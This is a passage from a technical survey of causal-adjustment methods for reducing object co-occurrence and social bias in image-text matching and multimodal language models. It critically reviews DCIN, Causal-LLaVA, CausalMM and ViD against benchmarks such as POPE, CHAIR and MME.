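S(V, T) = tanh(ψ(√(1 − λ) V, √λ z_V) · ψ(√(1 − λ) T, √λ z_T)).

Here z_V and z_T are the dictionary averages for the image and the text, ψ is a learned layer, and λ sets the weight of the dictionaries. In the derivation, P(T | do(V)) changes only the image side and P(V | do(T)) changes only the text side. The final score changes both sides, so it matches neither formula. Training only pushes the score of a true pair above the scores of the most similar wrong pairs.

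### Two dictionaries and a small weight

DCIN's baseline is GPO, a matching model named after its generalized pooling operator. GPO combines 36 region features into one image vector and the BERT vectors of a caption's words into one text vector. DCIN adds two dictionaries of 300 rows each, with objects, properties and actions in the ratio 7:2:1.

The linguistic dictionary consists of GloVe word vectors. For each concept in the visual dictionary, Li and colleagues average all the regions from every training picture that contains it, whereas VC R-CNN averaged only the boxes with the right label. DCIN's row for forks therefore also includes the plates, cakes and tables in the same pictures. It summarises a fork's usual surroundings, but a list of distinct confounder values should keep the fork separate from the cake.

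The derivation uses a linear score, so the average over the confounders can move inside it without NWGM. With the weights P(d₁) and P(d₂), the dictionaries contribute a constant vector c, and the score gains a term c · T, which would give each caption a fixed bonus or penalty regardless of the image. It could lower the scores of captions that the system returns too often, but it could not make "fork" less likely specifically for pictures of cake.

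Like CIIC, Li and colleagues let the weights depend on the input, which again brings the weights close to P(d | V). DCIN compares the image vector with all 600 rows and turns the similarities into weights with one softmax.

Li and colleagues describe λ as a confidence level, because the dictionaries only approximate the real confounders and omit details of the scene. They set it to 0.05, which multiplies the image vector by 0.97 and the dictionary average by 0.22. The backdoor formula has no such term, and the learned layer ψ can rescale both inputs, so λ is better understood as a tuning parameter. They tested values from 0 to 0.15 on the Flickr30k test set, and scores rose to a peak and then fell slightly. The main results use the same test set, so they are probably a little inflated.

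### An adjusted table of co-occurrences

Some earlier matching models also used tables of how often concepts appear together in a large dataset. Li and colleagues worry that such tables introduce new biases. In their count, the probability of a fork given a plate was 8.94%, which they consider surprisingly high for two concepts without a strong relationship, though many people would consider plates and forks fairly strongly related.

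DCIN-ek, the extended version of DCIN, replaces P(Y | X) in the table with P(Y | do(X)). It computes this from concept counts in Visual Genome, with other concepts as the confounder z. The counts include only images that are also in the MS-COCO or Flickr30k training sets, which keeps test images out. This part of DCIN does weight confounders by P(z), as VC R-CNN's first experiment did with object labels.

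A one-layer graph network then updates the vector for each of the 600 concepts. It takes a weighted sum of the concept vectors, with weights based on the table, transforms the sum, and adds it to the concept's own vector. The vector for plates thus receives some of the vector for forks, and adjustment changes the amount before DCIN looks anything up.

### Results on Flickr30k

The table splits rSum into its two directions, each with a maximum of 300. All versions use the GPO model.

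| Version | Image to text | Text to image | rSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 274.7 | 238.8 | 513.5 |
| Randomly initialized dictionaries | 273.4 | 241.6 | 515.0 |
| Linguistic dictionary only | 275.2 | 241.7 | 516.9 |
| Visual dictionary only | 274.9 | 242.3 | 517.2 |
| Both dictionaries (DCIN) | 276.2 | 242.9 | 519.1 |
| DCIN with unadjusted knowledge | 273.7 | 242.9 | 516.6 |
| DCIN with adjusted knowledge (DCIN-ek) | 278.0 | 243.5 | 521.5 |

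The two dictionaries add 5.6 points to rSum, an average of slightly less than one percentage point across the six recall figures. Most of the gain is in finding pictures for captions. The baseline row repeats the scores that the paper lists for the original GPO, so Li and colleagues may not have retrained it. SoftPool, a different pooling method with no causal motivation, brought the GPO model's rSum to 517.9.

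The comparison between the last two rows is the paper's best evidence for adjustment, because the two versions share a network and a source of knowledge and differ only in the numbers in the table. The unadjusted table lowers DCIN's rSum by 2.5 points, and the adjusted one raises it by 2.4. However, 4.3 points of that 4.9-point difference come from image-to-text search, which has only 1,000 queries. The adjusted table ranked the correct caption first for 22 more of them. Li and colleagues don't report repeated runs or the same comparison on MS-COCO, so this promising result needs replication.

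### What the random dictionary implies

Dictionaries that start as random vectors raise rSum by 1.5 points, about a quarter of DCIN's gain. They provide 2.8 of the 4.1 points that DCIN gains in text-to-image search, but make image-to-text search slightly worse. Li and colleagues conclude that random initialization can also reduce dataset bias, and cite the CATT paper in support.

That conclusion assumes that a higher rSum means less bias. The added trainable parts are a simpler explanation for the higher score, as with CATT's random dictionary, and nothing in the loss would turn the random rows into confounders.

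The random version is better used as a partial non-interventional control, because it has the same network but starts without confounder information. The real dictionaries score 4.1 points higher than this control, so meaningful starting vectors help. This could be because they represent confounders or because they give the network information about common concepts. Larger dictionaries also help, with rSum rising from 516.6 with 100 rows in each to 520.0 with 400.

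### MS-COCO and other base models

The gains are smaller on MS-COCO. The 1K column gives the average of five tests with 1,000 images each, and the 5K column gives the results of searching all 5,000 test images at once.

| Version | Flickr30k | MS-COCO 1K | MS-COCO 5K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 513.5 | 527.5 | 434.3 |
| DCIN | 519.1 | 528.7 | 437.4 |
| DCIN-ek | 521.5 | 529.1 | 438.0 |
| Ensemble of two models | 526.5 | 532.0 | 443.0 |

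Li and colleagues report improvements of 4.5 and 8.7 over the baseline on the two MS-COCO tests, but this compares their ensemble with a single GPO model. When single models are compared, the improvements are 1.6 and 3.7. Averaging the scores of two models, which does not address confounding, adds more on MS-COCO than the whole causal method does.

They also added DCIN to two other matching models and tested them on Flickr30k. VSRN's score rose from 488.3 to 496.8, and that of SVSE, a stronger model, rose from 520.5 to 524.0. The method therefore works with more than one base model, although the strongest of the three gained least. The evidence that any of these models became less biased is a set of selected search results, such as one where DCIN does not link a cake with a fork.

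### Removing objects from the training pictures

Kim, Koepke and colleagues (2023) measured this kind of error directly in *Exposing and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Cross-Modal Retrieval*. They erased all objects of one class from a picture and filled the gap with a plausible background. In one example, they removed a frisbee from a picture of dogs, and CLIP still returned a caption about two dogs sharing a frisbee.

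The paper's measure, ODmAP@1, is the percentage of edited pictures whose top caption mentions a remaining object but not the erased one. The candidates include captions from the training and validation sets, so that a suitable caption is more likely to exist.

Kim and colleagues used the same editing to make extra training pairs, 45,467 for MS-COCO and 4,650 for Flickr30k. They also deleted the erased object from each caption, so "Two dogs fighting over a frisbee" became "Two dogs fighting over". They trained three models on both the original and edited pairs. The table compares these with the same models trained on the original pairs only.

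| Model and dataset | Change in rSum | ODmAP@1, original pairs | ODmAP@1, with edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSE++, MS-COCO | +7.6 | 56.0 | 59.8 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | −0.8 | 59.8 | 70.1 |
| BLIP, MS-COCO | +2.5 | 65.3 | 71.6 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | +3.3 | 59.7 | 62.5 |
| CLIP, Flickr30k | +4.2 | 60.2 | 61.4 |
| BLIP, Flickr30k | +0.7 | 58.3 | 62.5 |

The largest reduction in bias came with a slight fall in rSum. CLIP's rSum on Flickr30k rose by 4.2 points, but its score on the bias measure improved by only 1.2. rSum and the bias measure can even move in opposite directions. When Kim and colleagues trained BLIP on ordinary Flickr30k pairs, its rSum rose by 26.4 points but its ODmAP@1 fell from 62.9 to 58.3. DCIN's gain of 5.6 rSum points is therefore weak evidence that it relies less on co-occurring objects.

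One reason for the mismatch, according to *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025), is that the scene's contribution to a CLIP score supports the right answer as long as test images combine objects and scenes the way the training images did.

Erasing an object is also closer to a real intervention than averaging over a dictionary, because it creates pictures of combinations that are scarce in the data, such as dogs without frisbees. The network then doesn't have to extrapolate to them.

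CLIP seems to have learned more than how to cope with retouched images. Kim and colleagues edited the training and test images in the same way, but when they filled the gaps in the training images with black instead, ODmAP@1 on MS-COCO was still 68.9. The wording of the new captions mattered more. With captions from an off-the-shelf captioning model, the score was only 61.9, perhaps because such a model also names absent objects.

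The method needs a detector and an image editor, and it covers only objects that the editor can cleanly remove. The Flickr30k version distinguishes just four object classes, and ODmAP measures only searches that start from an image. Li and colleagues do not report ODmAP for DCIN.

### Later methods with a recorded confounder

Dictionaries are unnecessary if the confounder is in the data. *Towards Debiasing Frame Length Bias in Text-Video Retrieval via Causal Intervention* (2023) adjusts for the number of frames in a video clip by splitting the dataset by length and computing similarities within each part. Every clip has one length, so the values of z are known and do not overlap, unlike the objects in a photograph.

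For food pictures, the recorded confounder is a list of ingredients. Wang, Ngo and Lim (2025), in *Towards Unbiased Cross-Modal Representation Learning for Food Image-to-Recipe Retrieval*, search for the recipe that matches a photograph of a dish. Their graph contains an image I, a recipe R and a separate node S for the match between them, which avoids arrows in both directions. They replace the weight P(ingredient | I, R) with P(ingredient | R).

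In the graph the researchers describe, however, ingredients affect the match only through the image and the recipe, and the formula already holds both fixed. P(S | I, R, ingredient) is therefore the same for every ingredient, so reweighting the ingredients does not change the result. Because the recipe is also unknown during a search, they substitute P(ingredient | I), the output of a classifier. Their network then adds the vectors of the predicted ingredients to the image vector.

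With 10,000 candidate recipes, using predicted ingredients raised recall at 1 from 29.9% to 34.4% for one base model and from 48.8% to 50.2% for a stronger one. When Wang and colleagues supplied the true ingredients instead, the first model's recall rose from 14.3% to 91.8% with about 50,000 candidates, which they take as support for the causal derivation. But counting shared ingredients did about as well when the ingredient list was perfect. The true list comes from the recipe that the system is trying to find, so it nearly identifies that recipe. The trained network did better with imperfect lists, reaching 20% recall when the classifier was about 10% accurate, whereas counting needed 50% accuracy to do the same.

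In a follow-up, *Mitigating Cross-modal Representation Bias for Multicultural Image-to-Recipe Retrieval*, Wang, Ngo and colleagues (2025) added cooking actions and tested CLIP-style models on recipes from five Asian countries. They report that recall at 1 rose from 16.9% to 18.0% for OpenCLIP, but only from 9.4% to 9.6% for M-CLIP. They contrast their approach with models that enrich the image vector with context, such as VLPCook. But VLPCook already uses CLIP to guess ingredients, so the two approaches differ more in how they are derived than in what information they add.

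Social bias in CLIP-style models raises a different problem, because the aim is to stop attributes such as gender from influencing the result. *CABIN* (Pang et al., 2025) trains a mapper on general image-text pairs to make image vectors independent of such attributes. Pang and colleagues say that this independence makes backdoor adjustment possible. But if the mapper succeeds, there is no confounding left to adjust for. The debiasing then comes entirely from the mapper, and one can test directly whether it succeeds.

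*CouCE* (2026), a method for finding pictures of the same class, treats the background as the confounder. An ordinary system ranks a dunlin above the correct sandpiper because the dunlin's habitat matches the one in the query. In the paper's graph, the background B affects the image X, and the network extracts spurious features Z from X that distort the similarity M. Backdoor adjustment blocks the path X ← B → Z → M. But do(X) leaves the arrows out of X in place, so the path X → Z → M stays open, and the shoreline in the image would still influence the adjusted quantity.

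*Forgive or forget* (2026) also applies front-door adjustment to text-to-audio search, using rewritten versions of the query as the mediator to keep toxic recordings out of the top results. The paper names the embedding model as the unobserved confounder. Because one model processes every query, this raises the same difficulty as the single pretraining dataset in captioning.

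## Causal-LLaVA: backdoor adjustment in a large multimodal model (2025)

The captioners and matching models described so far are small by current standards, and most do a single task. In *Causal-LLaVA*, released in May 2025, Hu, Wang and colleagues argue that earlier causal methods relied on task-specific architectures and smaller models, which limits how far they can scale. They cite the interventional object detector and DCIN as forerunners. Their system builds backdoor adjustment into LLaVA, a general model that can describe a picture, answer questions about it and hold a conversation.

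In LLaVA, a vision encoder, CLIP, turns the picture into feature vectors. A projector converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them together with the user's question. Training keeps CLIP frozen. It first fits the projector on captioned pictures, then tunes the projector and the language model on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions and answers that a language model wrote about MS-COCO pictures.

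Instructions based on MS-COCO inherit its imbalances. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, examined the mistakes that LLaVA and three similar models made on pictures with a dining table. On average, 56% to 66% of the absent objects a model named were among the ten classes that most often appear with dining tables. Frequency alone may explain part of this, since 42% to 55% of the absent objects named across all pictures were among the ten most common classes overall. Hu and colleagues wanted to find where in the network the association arises.

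### Clustering around the dining table

The Causal-LLaVA paper averaged LLaVA's vectors for each object class and plotted the averages using principal component analysis, which keeps only the few directions in which the vectors vary most. It then marked the dining table and the ten objects that most often appear with it at successive stages of the network.

| Stage | Dining table and its ten companions |
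|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP encoder | spread out |
| Trained projector | tightly clustered |
| Language model, layers 1 to 15 | clustered |
| Language model, layer 30 | more dispersed |
| Language model, layer 40 (the last) | clustered |

The plots for cars and for the vectors of words in the text look similar. Hu and colleagues conclude that training on biased instructions entangles the vectors of objects that appear together, so a table in the picture makes the model more likely to mention a chair. They attribute the looser arrangement at layer 30 to a shift from understanding the picture to predicting the next word.

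The paper describes a strong correlation between clustering and co-occurrence, but supports it only with plots and gives no coefficient or measure of distance. The forks, bowls and cups that appear with a dining table are also related in meaning, since they are all tableware, and a language model would probably give them similar vectors without any training on images. A better test would compare objects that appear together but are not alike, such as a dog and a frisbee, with objects that are alike but seldom appear together, such as a zebra and a cow.

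Inside the language model, attention also mixes information from different parts of a picture, so a table's vector picks up information about the chairs around it. The projector handles each vector separately, so the clustering there is harder to explain by such mixing.

### The module in the final layer

Causal-LLaVA's graph has a visual confounder D_v and a textual confounder D_t, much like CIIC's. Both influence the hidden state h, the vector from which the language model predicts the next word W, and both influence W directly. The backdoor formula for an intervention on h is

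P(W | do(h)) = Σ_d_v P(d_v) Σ_d_t P(d_t) P(W | h, d_v, d_t).

NWGM moves the averages inside the softmax. The network then computes

softmax(g(h) + A(h, D_v) + A(h, D_t)),

where g(h) is the language model's ordinary output and each A is a lookup in a confounder dictionary:

A(x, D) = softmax(x(DW_k)ᵀ / √σ) DW_v W_o.

Here D has one row for each object class, σ is the length of a row, and W_k, W_v and W_o are learned matrices. The inner softmax turns the similarity between x and each row into a weight. Hu and colleagues add this module to the last layer of the language model.

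The paper describes the backdoor formula as integrating all values of z fairly, under a uniform prior. Uniform weights, however, would make each lookup return the same vector for every picture. According to the appendix, the researchers make the weights depend on h to prevent this. Causal-LLaVA therefore departs from P(z) for the same reason as the earlier systems.

### The module in the projector

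A second module corrects the vectors before they reach the language model. For a CLIP feature f, the new projector computes

projector(f) + A(f, D_p),

where D_p is a dictionary of projected visual features. Hu and colleagues again cite NWGM, although the projector's output is not a set of word probabilities. They justify the step with the hypothesis that unbiased features will lead to unbiased predictions. This is plausible, but the derivation does not establish it.

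Causal-LLaVA leaves CLIP's own features unadjusted and argues that CLIP's varied training data and frozen weights approximately block the confounding there. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, had treated pretraining as the main source of confounding in captioning. Freezing CLIP prevents LLaVA's training from adding bias to it, but keeps any bias it already has, such as the bias Kim and colleagues exposed by erasing a frisbee.

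### Building the dictionaries

Each row of the projector's dictionary is an average of the projector's outputs, which mean little until the projector has had some training. Hu and colleagues therefore first train an ordinary LLaVA for a tenth of an epoch. They then run 5,000 samples from LLaVA-Instruct through this checkpoint and average the vectors for each object class. They build the visual and textual dictionaries for the final layer in a similar way.

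Rare classes, such as hair dryers, may appear in only a few of the 5,000 samples. The rows also stay fixed while training keeps changing the vectors that the model compares with them.

A more basic difficulty is that if biased training pulls the vectors for tables and chairs together, as the paper argues, their rows in the dictionary may already be close to each other. A lookup for a table would then give considerable weight to the row for chairs. The learned matrices could separate the two vectors by using these rows to subtract what tables and chairs have in common. But the model still learns by predicting the next word of the same biased answers, so nothing specifically encourages it to do this.

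### How POPE and MME work

Besides CHAIR, the main tests are two sets of yes-or-no questions. POPE, which Li and colleagues introduced in their 2023 paper, asks whether a given object is in the picture. It uses 500 MS-COCO pictures and asks about three present and three absent objects in each. The absent objects are chosen in three ways:

- random: any absent classes
- popular: the absent classes that are most common in the dataset
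- adversarial: the absent classes that most often accompany the objects in the picture.

The adversarial version is the most relevant to confounding. POPE's main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of present objects that receive a "yes"). A model that answers "yes" to everything has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 is 66.67. The Causal-LLaVA paper does not name its POPE measure, but its figures for InstructBLIP, mPLUG-Owl and Shikra match the F1 scores in *Shikra* (2023), while its figures for MiniGPT-4 do not.

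*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) pairs each picture with two questions, one answered "yes" and the other "no". The perception part has ten subtasks. Four cover the existence, number, position and colour of objects, and one covers reading text. The other five test recognition of film posters, celebrities, scenes, landmarks and artworks. The score for each subtask is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of pictures for which both answers are correct, so the maximum is 200 per subtask and 2,000 in total. Random guessing scores 50 + 25 = 75 points per subtask, or 750 in total.

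### Results on three base models

Hu and colleagues tested their method on LLaVA, using LLaMA-2 language models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and on LLaVA-1.5, a stronger successor. Recall in this table is the percentage of objects in a picture that the description mentions.

| Model | CHs (%) | CHi (%) | Recall (%) | POPE random | POPE adversarial | MME perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
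| LLaVA 7B | 33.0 | 9.5 | 65.6 | 71.70 | 67.21 | 714 |
| Causal-LLaVA 7B | 30.9 | 9.2 | 65.9 | 72.72 | 67.48 | 757 |
| LLaVA 13B | 30.3 | 8.7 | 65.9 | 78.60 | 70.07 | 711 |
| Causal-LLaVA 13B | 28.2 | 8.5 | 66.1 | 79.54 | 70.81 | 872 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 52.1 | 14.9 | 79.4 | 87.34 | 84.21 | 1,509 |
| Causal-LLaVA-1.5 7B | 51.4 | 14.8 | 79.9 | 88.18 | 84.55 | 1,522 |

Every score in the table improves. CHs, the share of descriptions that mention an absent object, falls while recall rises slightly, so the reduction does not come from the models mentioning fewer of the objects that are present.

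It is harder to judge whether the reductions in CHs are larger than chance alone would produce, because the paper does not state how many pictures it used for CHAIR. The 2.1-point fall for LLaVA 7B would be about 1.4 times the standard error of either figure with 1,000 pictures, and about three times with 5,000.

On POPE, Causal-LLaVA improves the adversarial score the least on all three base models, although that score should improve the most if adjustment mainly weakened the links between objects that appear together. For LLaVA-1.5, the gains are 0.84 points on random questions, 0.52 on popular ones and 0.34 on adversarial ones. The three versions contain the same questions about present objects, so the difference must come mainly from the questions about absent ones. LLaVA 7B's adversarial score also starts very close to 66.67, the score for always answering "yes", and stays close to it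 with Causal-LLaVA.

### The 22.6% gain on MME

The paper's largest improvement is on MME perception, where the 13B model's score rose 22.6%, from 711 to 872. But 711 is below the 750 points expected from random guessing. Fu and colleagues' results suggest that a model can fall below that level by always giving the same answer. PandaGPT, for instance, got exactly half of the colour questions right but never both questions about the same picture, which is the pattern that constant answers would produce. A model that answers this way could gain 25 points on a subtask by answering at random instead.

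A weaker habit of answering "yes" could therefore explain part of the 161-point gain. Guessing alone should not produce a score of 872, so the adjusted 13B model probably perceives more. The 7B model's score of 757 is only 7 points above the guessing level. Hu and colleagues report only the total, so it is unclear how much of either gain comes from questions about whether objects exist and how much from questions about other things, such as film posters and celebrities.

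### Results on general benchmarks

The researchers also checked that the adjustment did not damage other abilities. The table gives the change in score for each base model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | LLaVA 7B | LLaVA 13B | LLaVA-1.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | a broad range of visual skills | +0.2 | +2.8 | +1.3 |
| MM-Vet | open-ended conversation about pictures | +2.9 | +1.3 | +1.5 |
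| VQA-v2 | short answers about everyday pictures | +0.7 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| GQA | questions that need several steps of reasoning | +0.4 | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| VizWiz | questions from blind people about their own photographs | +0.1 | +3.7 | −0.6 |
| TextVQA | reading text in pictures | 0.0 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| ScienceQA | science questions with pictures | +1.0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

The results show no sign of a general loss, although VizWiz accuracy for LLaVA-1.5 fell from 50.1% to 49.5%. Some gains are at least as large as those on the hallucination tests. This could mean that better object features help with many tasks, but such gains would also be expected if the additional parameters made the model somewhat more capable overall.

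### Whether the gain shrinks on stronger models

CHs falls by 2.1 points on both versions of LLaVA but by 0.7 on LLaVA-1.5. In the earlier experiments with VC R-CNN on question answering and DCIN on matching, the strongest base models also gained the least. A stronger model may have less bias left to correct, or it may already have learned what the new module provides.

Three base models are too few to establish such a trend, especially as only one of them is much stronger than the others. LLaVA-1.5 also has a two-layer projector instead of LLaVA's linear one, takes larger images and trains on additional question-answering data, according to *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which introduced it. Any of these differences could affect how much an adjusted projector helps. The two older models do not clearly follow the trend either, since the 13B model gained almost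 four times as much as the 7B model on MME.

CHAIR scores are also hard to compare across base models. LLaVA-1.5 has a much higher CHs than LLaVA, although it does far better on POPE. Its descriptions cover more of the objects in a picture, which gives it more chances to make errors. Li and colleagues found that changing the request from a "short caption" to a "brief description" raised LLaVA's CHs from 32.7% to 62.7% and the average length of its answers from 64 to 91 words.

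For the first stage of training on the two older LLaVA models, Hu and colleagues doubled the batch size to 256 and halved the learning rate to 0.001 to keep training stable with the additional parameters. They left the other settings at their defaults and do not report a baseline with the changed settings. The adjustment was therefore not the only change to these two models, which also had the larger reductions in CHs.

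This could also matter for the diagnosis. With the same amount of data, doubling the batch size halves the number of updates, and a lower learning rate makes each one smaller. If training the projector on biased data causes the clustering, fewer, smaller updates might reduce it without any dictionary.

### How much LLaVA-1.5's scores vary

An improvement of 0.34 points on adversarial POPE amounts to about ten more correct answers out of 3,000. The same model can score very differently under another test procedure. LLaVA-1.5 7B had an adversarial F1 of 84.21 in the Causal-LLaVA paper, but 77.57 with regular decoding in *Do You Keep an Eye on What I Ask?* (2025). Three repetitions had a standard deviation of 0.57 points, which does not include variation from retraining the model.

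*Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.1 to 1.1 points, depending on the benchmark, across three training runs of 7B models on LLaVA-1.5's instruction data. All the runs used the data in the same order, so the full variation is probably larger. POPE may be steadier than most tests. Its standard deviation was only 0.09 points over three runs in *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026), but those runs gave extra training to a 2B model that already scored nearly 90. Repeated runs also use the same test questions, so they don't measure the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which is the larger source when comparing models, according to *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026).

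Errors in POPE's answer key make small differences even harder to interpret. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) relabelled all 500 pictures and found that 9.3% of the "yes" answers were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" answers. After they corrected the labels and removed ambiguous questions, the model that had ranked first of 17 by average F1 dropped to tenth.

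### What the ablations leave open

Hu and colleagues tested the two modules separately on LLaVA 7B.

| Where the module is | CHs (%) | POPE adversarial | MME perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 33.0 | 67.21 | 714 |
| Final layer only | 32.7 | 67.24 | 726 |
| Projector only | 31.9 | 67.33 | 749 |
| Both | 30.9 | 67.48 | 757 |

On its own, the final-layer module has almost no effect on hallucination, although it is the one that follows the derivation of P(W | do(h)). The projector module helps more, but its derivation is weaker. The researchers suggest that a correction in the last layer comes too late to undo bias from earlier layers. That fits their diagnosis, but a more expressive projector should also help LLaVA without any causal adjustment. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* found that replacing LLaVA's linear projector with a two-layer network improved the model.

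Causal-LLaVA adds many parameters. A hidden state in LLaMA-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, so each square matrix in the formula for A contains about 17 million parameters. The projector module needs two or three of these matrices, depending on whether W_k and W_v are the same, while LLaVA's original linear projector has only about 4 million parameters in all. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports a non-interventional control with the same number of parameters, a test with a random dictionary, or a repeated training run. The random-dictionary test would have been particularly useful because random dictionaries produced part of the gain in both CATT and DCIN.

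Another ablation varied which learned matrices the lookup uses and measured the results after the first stage of training. CHs was 27.7% with a single matrix for W_k and W_v, 28.1% with separate matrices and 29.5% without the module. Two other arrangements had far lower CHs, at 16.1% and 17.3%, but only because the models no longer described the pictures properly. They mentioned about 17% of the objects present, and roughly a quarter of the objects they mentioned were absent. The researchers recognise these as failures, and they show that a fall in CHs means little unless recall and CHi are reported too.

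The paper's last evidence is a new set of plots in which the dining table moves away from its companions until they are fully separate at layer 40. But the module adds a different mixture of class vectors to each kind of object, which could push the class averages apart whether or not it removes confounding. Also, if entangled vectors were the main cause of hallucination, separating them completely should prevent most of these errors, yet CHs fell by only 2.1 points on the two older models. Either the plots exaggerate the change, or most of the errors have other causes.

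### The cost of adjustment inside a large model

Hu and colleagues trained Causal-LLaVA on eight Nvidia H20 graphics processors and name the computing requirement as their main limitation. Building the dictionaries added about an hour, compared with roughly 26 hours to train LLaVA-1.5 on eight A100 processors. They do not report their total training time or how much the modules slow the model down.

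The modules probably slow inference only slightly, since each lookup involves only one row per object class, and for LLaMA-2-7B all the new matrices would add about 2% to the number of parameters. The larger drawback is that the modules have to be trained along with the model. Adjusting an existing model this way therefore requires its training data and enough computing power to repeat much of its training, whereas methods that act at inference leave the trained model unchanged.

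## Other causal corrections tried on large models (2024 to 2026)

Causal-LLaVA adds new modules to a model and trains them, which takes a lot of compute. Since 2024, researchers have tried to avoid this by changing a trained model's attention or output scores while it answers, adding a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning, or sampling several written chains of reasoning. A 2026 medical system keeps the confounder dictionary but uses it in a smaller network and combines it with an instrumental variable.

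None of the papers below reports testing a leading 2026 model. The newest multimodal models in them are Gemma 3, Qwen2-VL and InternVL2.5, and the 2026 papers used older models such as LLaVA and GPT-3.5.

### Replacing the attention maps

*Mitigating Modality Prior-Induced Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) uses attention as the treatment. In its causal graph, the knowledge stored in the vision encoder and the language model influences both the attention weights and the output. The paper's method, CausalMM, runs the model again with altered attention weights, which can be random, all equal, or reversed so that the highest becomes the lowest. In the vision encoder, CausalMM can also shuffle the weights among positions.

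Each candidate word i then receives the score

ℓ_i + γ[(ℓ_i − v_i) + (ℓ_i − t_i)],

where ℓ_i is the ordinary score, v_i and t_i are the scores with damaged attention in the vision encoder and the language model, and γ sets the strength. The correction favours words that depend on attention over words the model would produce anyway. Suppose "fork" scores 2.0 and "spoon" 1.5, and damaging the visual attention lowers them to 1.9 and 0.7. With γ = 1 and only the visual correction, the new scores are 2.1 and 2.3, so "spoon" wins.

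CausalMM does not average over any confounder values, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as backdoor adjustment. Their confounder, the knowledge in the model's weights, is constant across pictures, so it has the same problem as the single pretraining dataset in captioning. The method doesn't need an adjustment formula because replacing an attention map is a real intervention on the network, and researchers can observe the result directly.

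CausalMM calculates the effect of attention on one answer, then amplifies that effect. This helps if the attention is on the right part of the picture, but it could make the error worse if the cake has drawn attention away from the spoon. The graph allows for this distraction because it has an arrow from the stored visual knowledge to the attention weights.

Zhou and colleagues report large gains on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, with an average improvement of 5.37% on POPE and up to 164 points on MME. On VLind-Bench, which measures how much a model relies on language patterns instead of the picture, they report a total of 143.7 points over six indicators. Visual contrastive decoding, an earlier method that subtracts the scores for a distorted picture, did not significantly improve LLaVA-1.5's performance on VLind-Bench.

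Part of the gain could come simply from the model choosing its most probable word more often. If damaged attention leaves all words with similar scores, the formula mainly widens the gaps between the original scores. Zhou and colleagues drew each word at random according to its probability, so wider gaps would favor the top word. A comparison with the same model always choosing its most probable word would separate this effect from the rest of the gain.

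### Attention masks against gender bias

A large multimodal model may describe a female guard as a man because its training text links guards with men. *ViD* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent such errors by controlling which tokens can attend to which others. It compares five attention masks and selects visual-to-language attention, in which text tokens attend to image tokens but not the reverse.

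They support this choice with a lemma. In their graph, image content V and text content W feed into a joint representation Z, which produces the answer. Learned stereotypes U influence both Z and the answer. The lemma states that Z becomes independent of U once an intervention fixes V and the mask is in place.

The graph has an arrow directly from U to Z. Fixing V does not remove it, so the mask has to. According to the proof, the mask removes this arrow when it suppresses visual-to-language attention, and closes the other path, U → W → Z, when it suppresses language-to-visual attention. But ViD keeps visual-to-language attention, because the picture could not inform the answer without it, so by the proof's reasoning the direct path stays open. The paper also describes settings that partly suppress this attention in some layers, but that would only weaken the path.

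A more basic problem is that a mask removes connections between tokens, while stereotypes are stored in the weights that process every remaining token. A text token that attends to a guard's uniform in the image can still lead to the word "man". In LLaVA, the image normally comes before the question and tokens can attend only to earlier ones, so the image tokens have little text to attend to even without the mask. The graph also contains no backdoor path from V to Z, since U has no arrow to V. Zhao and colleagues call their graph "a conceptual heuristic", and the lemma does not justify a stronger description.

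The table shows their comparison on 5,000 pictures from FACET, half of men and half of women. A score of 1 is best.

| Attention allowed | Score | Answers naming a gender (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LLaVA | 0.9274 | 100 |
| Within the image only | 0.9995 | 9.3 |
| Within the text only | 0.9988 | 4.9 |
| Text reads image (ViD) | 0.9908 | 95.8 |
| Image reads text | 0.9994 | 0.2 |
| Both directions | 0.9938 | 90.4 |

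According to the derivation, attention in both directions should bring the bias back, but it scored slightly better than ViD, although fewer answers named a gender. The score is also doubtful. Zhao and colleagues say they exclude answers that name no gender, but that leaves only nine answers when the image attends to the text, and nine right-or-wrong results cannot average 0.9994. The score probably gives some credit to answers that name no gender.

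However, answers that name no gender cannot explain the whole gain. On MS-COCO, LLaVA's score rose from 0.6708 to 0.9978, while the share of answers naming a gender fell only from 100% to 91%. On adversarial POPE, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 82.6% to 83.1%, but the share of present objects it recognised fell from 82.3% to 75.8%.

### Subtracting what the context predicts

In a dataset for detecting sarcasm, posts that mention the weather or show a ceramic mug are sarcastic unusually often. Wu, Huang and Wu (2025), in *Beyond Spurious Signals*, measure how much such details affect a model and subtract the result. They mask the meaningful parts of the text, leaving only its incidental context, and do the same for the picture by altering the regions that receive the most attention. The model then makes three predictions, which the method combines as

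p̃ = p₀ − αp_i − βp_t.

p₀ comes from the full post, p_i from the picture's context without any text, and p_t from the text's context without any picture. Suppose the three probabilities of sarcasm are 0.55, 0.70 and 0.60. With α = β = 0.4, "sarcastic" gets 0.55 − 0.28 − 0.24 = 0.03 and "not sarcastic" gets 0.45 − 0.12 − 0.16 = 0.17, so the verdict changes from sarcastic to not sarcastic. The results add up to 0.2, so they are scores rather than probabilities.

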